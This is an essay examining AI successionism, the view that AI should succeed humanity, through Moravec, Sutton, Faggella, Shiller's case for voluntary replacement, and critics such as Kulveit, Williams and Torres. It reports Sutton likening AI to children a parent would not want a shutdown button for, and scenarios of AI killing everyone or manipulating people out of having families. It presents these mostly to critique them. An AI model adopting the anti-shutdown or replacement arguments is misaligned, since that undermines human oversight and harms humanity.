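Moravec and Sutton wanted people to welcome succession as well as expect it. Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman* quotes Moravec on a "post-biological life" in which "the children of our minds" flourish. It also quotes Sutton's advice not to resist succession, even though AI might "displace us from existence". This view, successionism, runs together three claims:

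- AI successors could have value, so that it would matter how their lives went.
- Their existence could make up for human extinction.
- Humans ought to give way to them.

Each claim is stronger than the one before. Someone might think a happy machine's life matters as much as a person's, but deny that any number of such lives would make up for losing humanity. Someone else might agree that a world of AI would be better than ours but see no duty to make room for it, just as a couple has no duty to give their house to a larger and happier family.

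### Who wants AI to take over?

Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) describes an invitation-only symposium in New York in September 2025. Its organiser, the AI market researcher Dan Faggella, wants people to build a "worthy successor", an AI so impressive that they would want it to replace humanity. The guests included people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, and from think tanks that shape American AI policy. A researcher at a major AI company told Vox's reporter that he could accept human extinction, because AI has learned from human writing and so the human spirit would live on.

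Vox concludes that successionism is not a fringe view and is becoming highly influential. The symposium shows that some people in the industry are interested in the view, but not everyone who attended agreed with it. One speaker, the former congressman Brad Carson, argued that AI should stay a tool. Others were transhumanists, who want to enhance humans and keep some version of humanity going. Vox also mentions prominent supporters of effective accelerationism, a movement that wants AI to develop as fast as possible. Its founder, the physicist Guillaume Verdon, has written that it has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate", but an investor can want faster AI without wanting humans to disappear.

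Landymore reports in *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind* that the writer David A. Price has called successionists in the industry "cheerful apocalyptics". Sutton told Price that AI systems are like children, and asked whether a parent would want a button to turn off a child who misbehaved. When Price asked whether he would be at peace with AI wiping out humanity, Sutton began his answer by denying that there is "anything sacred about human DNA" (Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'* reproduces part of the exchange). According to Qureshi's summary of a 2026 podcast interview, the writer Jasmine Sun argues that so few people can build frontier AI that their personal beliefs may affect decisions for the whole of civilisation.

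The public seems much less keen. In the Sentience Institute's 2023 survey of American adults, 69 per cent supported a ban on sentient AI and 63 per cent a ban on AI smarter than humans. Yet 38 per cent supported legal rights for sentient AI, so at least 7 per cent must have supported both banning it and giving it rights if it existed. These views are consistent, because a person can accept that AI could have value and still not want anyone to make it.

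Noemi Dreksler, Lucius Caviola and colleagues (2025) asked 582 AI researchers and 838 members of the American public about AI with subjective experience. The median researcher gave a 25 per cent chance that such AI would exist by 2034 and a 70 per cent chance by 2100. The public's medians were 30 and 60 per cent. Both groups were divided over whether anyone should create it. The surveys covered making and protecting conscious AI, so they do not show how many researchers would want it to replace people.

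### Shiller's argument for replacement

The philosopher Derek Shiller's *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017) makes the most careful case for AI succeeding humanity. Shiller assumes that people will be able to build artificial minds that resemble natural ones in every morally important way, including consciousness. He also assumes that it will be comparatively easy to leave out human failings such as ageing, cruelty and desires that nobody could satisfy.

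Shiller then defends the principle that people should greatly improve the well-being of future generations if they can do so with comparatively little sacrifice, even if this changes who will exist. Most people already think it would be wrong to heat the planet for our own profit, even though the people harmed would not have existed under a different policy. If we have reason not to make the future worse for whoever lives in it, he argues, it is hard to see why we would have no reason to make it better.

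The last step is that the same resources could produce more well-being by supporting artificial people instead of humans. Suppose the land and energy that support one human with a well-being of 60 could support four artificial people with a well-being of 90 each. Those resources would then produce 360 units of well-being instead of 60. Shiller concludes that once such artificial lives are possible, humans should engineer their own extinction and devote the world's resources to artificial people.

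He does not mean that anyone should be killed or forced to be childless. Each generation could instead be smaller than the last, and the last humans would have their artificial progeny for company. He claims only that this would be "the good and decent thing" to do, and leaves open whether people would have a duty to do it.

Shiller considers whether lives might be better for being imperfect, since an achievement means more when failure was possible. He replies that designers could give artificial people whatever imperfections were good for them, and that humans are unlikely to have ended up with the ideal amount of misery by luck. He also considers whether people should improve themselves instead, but answers that it will probably be easier to build good lives from scratch than to repair bodies that nobody designed for repair. Even perfected humans would need a lot of food and space.

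His reply about diversity concedes more. He says that if the human species is worth preserving for variety's sake, people could keep small communities of humans and use nearly everything else for AI. Humanity would then not go extinct, so the question changes from whether it should continue to how much of the world it should have.

In a footnote, Shiller says it is about as plausible that people should also eradicate all animal life on Earth, which would end the suffering of wild animals. Many readers will take this as a sign that a premise is false. Shiller expects that reaction and suggests three premises to reject: that people can make artificial minds and know that they have done so, that AI could replace what is valuable about humans, and that we owe much to future generations. A fourth weak point is the premise that extinction would require little sacrifice from people alive today.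 For many people, having no children or grandchildren would be one of the greatest losses of their lives, and an artificial companion might not make up for it.

### Worthy successors and strange descendants

Faggella appeals less to happiness than to what minds could become. He compares consciousness to a flame and humanity to a torch that carries it, and asks why people should insist on this torch if AI could carry the flame further and experience forms of value that humans cannot imagine. His show, The Trajectory, includes more than two dozen interviews about which posthuman intelligences would "deserve to steer the future".

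That standard is high, and an AI could fail to meet it. A successionist who takes it seriously has reason to oppose most of the systems that might take over. But if the most important forms of value are beyond human imagination, people can't easily check whether an AI has them.

The economist Robin Hanson argues that people who dread AI successors often compare them with today's humans. He expects our distant biological descendants to differ greatly from us too, in their values as well as their bodies, and thinks they might seem just as alien. If we accept those descendants, he sees little reason to reject artificial ones merely for being different.

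This is a good reply to anyone who objects only that AI would be strange. Vox's reporter, who opposes successionism, accepts that people will not look the same in a thousand years. But the comparison could also lead someone to worry more about their biological descendants, rather than less about AI. Change across human generations also differs from a change to AI, because parents raise each generation and pass on much of what they care about, so large changes build up from small ones that somebody could resist. A family also still has biological descendants even if their opinions become odd.

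### Evolution does not confer value

Some successionists appeal to a supposed direction of evolution. Verdon describes his movement as having faith in the universe's drive towards more intelligent systems. But evolution has no goal, and even a real trend towards intelligence would not show that the result was good. Faggella often uses *potentia* for the powers that help living things to persist. Such powers are close to fitness, and the infectious cancers of Tasmanian devils have them too, so they are not enough to make a successor good. He can reply that he also wants successors to be conscious, but then their consciousness is the reason to value them, and the evolutionary argument adds nothing.

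Shiller avoids this mistake. He says evolution promoted traits that helped our ancestors survive, not traits that made them happy, and he uses this to explain why human lives fall short of what they could be.

The same reasoning applies to the successors, because selection could act on them after humans were gone. If joyful AI systems made up 99 per cent of a population but multiplied 1 per cent more slowly per generation than joyless ones, they would become a minority after about 460 generations, or between 115 and 460 years at the rate Lo and Zhao assume for AI. The eventual result would resemble Bostrom's future without consciousness. Shiller could answer that wise successors would control their own reproduction, and they might, but his assumption that designers can leave out bad traits would then have to hold for as long as the successors lasted, with no humans to correct them.

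### Would the successors feel anything?

Shiller admits that he cannot properly defend the assumption that artificial minds could be conscious, but he sketches one argument for it. Neurons seem to control everything we do, so if engineers could reproduce what neurons do, they could build creatures that acted as we do for similar reasons. We think other animals have experiences partly because similar processes make them behave like us, and the same reasoning should apply to these creatures.

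The argument works best for a machine that closely copies a brain. It is weaker for a language model, which has learned from human writing how people describe their feelings and could produce such descriptions whether or not it has any. Jan Kulveit (2025), in *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, adds that selection makes these descriptions even less reliable. On platforms with little moderation, the AI personas that spread are those that get help from users, and claiming to be conscious is a good way to get it. Commercial developers often instruct their models to deny being conscious, so a model's denial is not good evidence either.

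People trying to choose a worthy successor would therefore face the problem in Harris's model, where evaluators reward systems for seeming good as well as for being good, and some of the systems that seemed happiest might feel nothing.

In the example with 60 and 360 units, replacement has the higher expected value if the AI has more than a one-in-six chance of being conscious. At exactly one in six, however, there would be a five-in-six chance that people had given up every human life and created no well-being in return. Keeping a tenth of the resources for humans would avoid that outcome and, if the AI were conscious, would reduce total well-being by only about 8 per cent. Waiting would also sacrifice little, since a century spent studying consciousness would take up one ten-thousandth of an artificial utopia that could last a million years.

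Shiller calls doubts about artificial consciousness "very reasonable", but warns that they don't answer the moral question. Someone whose only objection to AI succession is that machines feel nothing would have to change their position if a better science of consciousness showed that machines do feel.

### Who has agreed to this?

Kulveit argues that most people want their children to inherit the future, so successionists could get their way mainly by force or trickery. Some successionists seem untroubled by this. A biologist at the New York symposium told Vox's reporter that AI should take control of its own evolution and ours, and that only a select group of people would reach the next stage.

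In *Human Extinction* (2023), the philosopher Émile Torres separates what is bad about *going* extinct, such as the deaths and suffering along the way, from what is bad about *being* extinct, such as the loss of everything later generations would have enjoyed. Happy successors could make up only for the second. If a superintelligence killed eight billion people, nothing that came afterwards would compensate them.

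Torres also distinguishes terminal extinction, in which our species disappears for ever, from final extinction, in which it disappears without leaving successors. Replacement by superintelligence would be terminal but not final. People who say they want to prevent extinction may therefore want different things. One might mean that no one should wipe out humanity, while another would be content for humanity to end if the right machines replaced it.

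Shiller answers the objection about consent by ruling out force. He grants that people may have a right to natural children if they want them. These concessions make his proposal much less threatening, but also much less likely to work, because natural selection would act against it.

If 99 per cent of people agreed to have no children, 80 million would still refuse. If those 80 million had three children per couple and all their descendants shared their outlook, the population would return to eight billion in a little over 300 years. If only two-thirds of the children in each generation shared it, the group that refused would stay the same size. Voluntary extinction could therefore succeed only if nearly everyone agreed or if the children of those who refused kept changing their minds. Anyone determined to bring about extinction would have a reason to force the remaining people not to have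 children.

Kulveit also argues that people alive today have no right to decide on extinction for all potential future humans, or to betray the ancestors who struggled to get us here. The point about potential humans is hard to use against Shiller, because if they have a claim to be born, then presumably so do potential artificial people, and there could be far more of them. An objection based on what most people want for their own children avoids this problem.

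### May people prefer people?

According to Vox, Google co-founder Larry Page accused Elon Musk of "speciesism" in 2015 because Musk did not want digital minds to take over. The term implies that preferring one's own species is like racism. Shiller similarly says that attachment to our existence resembles well-known biases in favour of our own sex or race.

Bernard Williams had answered this kind of charge in "The Human Prejudice", an essay published posthumously in 2006. He denied that there is a cosmic point of view from which humans matter more or less than anything else. He held that humans matter to humans, and that this needs no further justification. He thought the comparison with racism fails because racists usually have to invent a further reason for their contempt, whereas "it's a human being" already works as a reason. He then imagined wise and benevolent aliens who conclude that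 the world would be better without us. He said the only question left for anyone inclined to agree with the aliens is which side they are on.

The AI researcher Nina Panickssery defends a similar partiality against successionists. On this view, people may want humans to continue without first proving that humans are the best possible beings, just as parents may feed their child without proving that she is the best in her class. Vox's reporter reaches the same conclusion by arguing that value is always value to someone, and that "we're valuable to us".

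Peter Singer, who made the charge of speciesism famous, replied to Williams that people also ask "Which side are you on?" in wars and ethnic conflicts, usually to stop anyone questioning the cause. He is right that people can use loyalty to justify terrible things, but we don't usually conclude that all loyalty is wrong. A mother may pay for her own daughter's education and not a stranger's, although she may not steal the stranger's money to do it. By the same standard, people may decline to create minds that would displace them, but they may not torment minds they have already created.

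Partiality protects humans less if it only means giving human well-being more weight. In the earlier example, someone who gave human well-being more than six times the weight of artificial well-being would keep the humans. But if engineers found a way to support a thousand happy AI systems in place of one person, the weight would have to be at least 1,500. Partiality can protect humans against ever more efficient successors only if it permits people to keep what they need to live and have children, however much good others could do with it. This permission rebuts the claim that humans ought to give way. It doesn't show that AI successors would lack value, but neither Williams nor Panickssery needs it to.

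### Could "we" include AI?

A successionist might accept partiality but say that AI is one of us. The philosopher Andrea Sauchelli has examined whether the "we" whose survival people care about could include AI. The answer depends on what defines the group, and if it is biology, an AI cannot belong. Roden (2013) argues in *The Disconnection Thesis* that the difference between humans and posthumans does not have to be some human essence that posthumans lack. He describes posthumans as beings that came from human society and became independent of it, so ancestry alone would not make them part of "us".

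Shared culture is a better reason to count AI as humanity's descendant, since models learn from human writing. The researcher who told Vox that the human spirit would survive in AI thought this was enough. But a library preserves human writing more faithfully than any model does, and few people would say that humanity had survived if only libraries with no readers remained. Descent from human culture matters here only if the successors also care about what they inherited.

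The group could also be a community whose members recognise one another's claims. A conscious AI that kept its promises and looked after its neighbours might well deserve to join. This is the strongest case for including AI, but it supports humans and AI living together, because admitting AI is no reason for humans to give up their own place.

Danaher makes a claim of this milder kind in *Why we should create artificial offspring*. He argues that doing so could make people's own lives more meaningful, partly because it helps to know that lives like ours will continue after we die. A researcher who spends forty years on a cure, for example, may care a good deal whether anyone will be left to use it. This reason for creating artificial offspring doesn't require humans to die out. If people were dying out anyway, such offspring might give the last generation something to work for.

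### A favourable case

Imagine that people gradually choose to have fewer children, with no pressure from AI or from one another, until the last human dies of old age. AI successors appear only after that, from machinery that people left ready. They are certainly conscious, they are happy, and they stay that way.

Most of the objections no longer apply, because nobody has died early or lost a choice, and there is no doubt that the successors are conscious. Someone partial to humans may still be sad, as people are sad when a language dies out even though every family chose to speak another one. But with the humans already gone, partiality gives no reason to prefer an empty planet. It seems reasonable to think that these successors have value and that the world is better with them than without them. Whether they make up for the end of humanity is less clear. They could replace the lost happiness,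 but perhaps not whatever was valuable about humans in particular. And since no humans gave way to the successors in this case, it doesn't help settle whether humans should.

If the successors appear earlier, while people still want children, the happiness is the same, but somebody has to give up land and energy, and partiality becomes a serious reason for people to refuse. If there is room for both, the case for human extinction depends on whether the successors should also get the last share of resources, and even Shiller would let a few humans keep that share.

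The decline might not be fully voluntary. Perhaps landowners earn more from data centres than from tenants, and housing becomes so expensive that couples who want three children can afford only one, though no law forbids them to have more. Or perhaps people find AI companions easier to live with than a spouse, and the companions talk them out of having families. The successors would be as happy as in the voluntary case, but the objection about consent applies again, and it is stronger the more the AI or its owners arranged the pressure.

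If the successors are probably conscious, the remaining doubt matters little so long as they come after a human decline that would have happened anyway, because a chance of happy lives is better than no lives. But the doubt matters a great deal if people chose to die out for the successors' sake, because they might have given up everything for machines that feel nothing.

If the successors are conscious and miserable, their lives still matter, so filling the planet with them would be worse than leaving it empty. If they start out happy but selection later removes their happiness, whether succession is good depends on how long the happy period lasts.

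In the last variation, AI kills everyone and then lives happily for a billion years. Shiller's argument does not support this, because the harm to living people is enormous. But someone who thinks that enough happiness can make up for any loss would have to say that the killing was wrong and the outcome still good. Many people will find that conclusion harder to accept than the premises behind it.

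Kulveit accuses successionists of defending the modest claim that some form of succession might one day be desirable, then relying on the much bolder claim that the kinds of succession likely to happen by default would be good. The favourable case supports only the modest claim. The successors in that case waited their turn, and none of the competitive pressures that Hendrycks or Kulveit and colleagues describe would make AI wait.

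### Why the idea spreads

Kulveit's essay mainly uses cultural evolution to explain why people come to believe in successionism. People who build AI usually know the argument that it could be disastrous, but they also want to think of themselves as good. Many are sad that machines may make their skills obsolete, frightened of extinction, or anxious not to end up on the wrong side of history. They have also grown up with the idea that technological progress makes life better. Ideas that relieve these tensions tend to spread, whether or not they are true.

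Successionism relieves several tensions at once, because it makes the people building AI heroes and the end of humanity a happy ending. Kulveit thinks people put it together from ideas that were already popular, such as guilt about what humans have done to nature, the fight against prejudice, and the thought that AI systems are our children. He acknowledges that people can also relieve the tension in other ways, such as by believing that the risk is small or that it is better for responsible people to build AI first.

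In the comments, the AI researcher Richard Ngo objected that it is bad form to explain opponents' psychology before answering their arguments. He added that someone could write much the same essay about people who worry about AI safety. Kulveit agreed that he should have used more than one example and said he had notes for an essay on beliefs about AI doom.

Explaining why people hold a belief does not show that it is false. If 10 per cent of AI developers would become successionists whether or not successionism were true, their belief would be no evidence either way. We would still have to examine the arguments. Kulveit says he is not assessing whether the ideas are true, though he thinks they are false and gives brief counterarguments in an appendix. His explanation is most useful to someone who is drawn to successionism and wants to know how far to trust that feeling. It has little bearing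 on Shiller's argument, because the premises can be judged on their own merits and the conclusion does not portray anyone as a hero.

The explanation is also untested. Kulveit expects the tension to be strongest among people close to AI development, so successionism should be more common inside AI laboratories than among similar engineers elsewhere. But it could also be more common there because people who already like the idea of artificial successors choose to work on AI. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to ask the same people about their views before they joined a laboratory and again a few years later.
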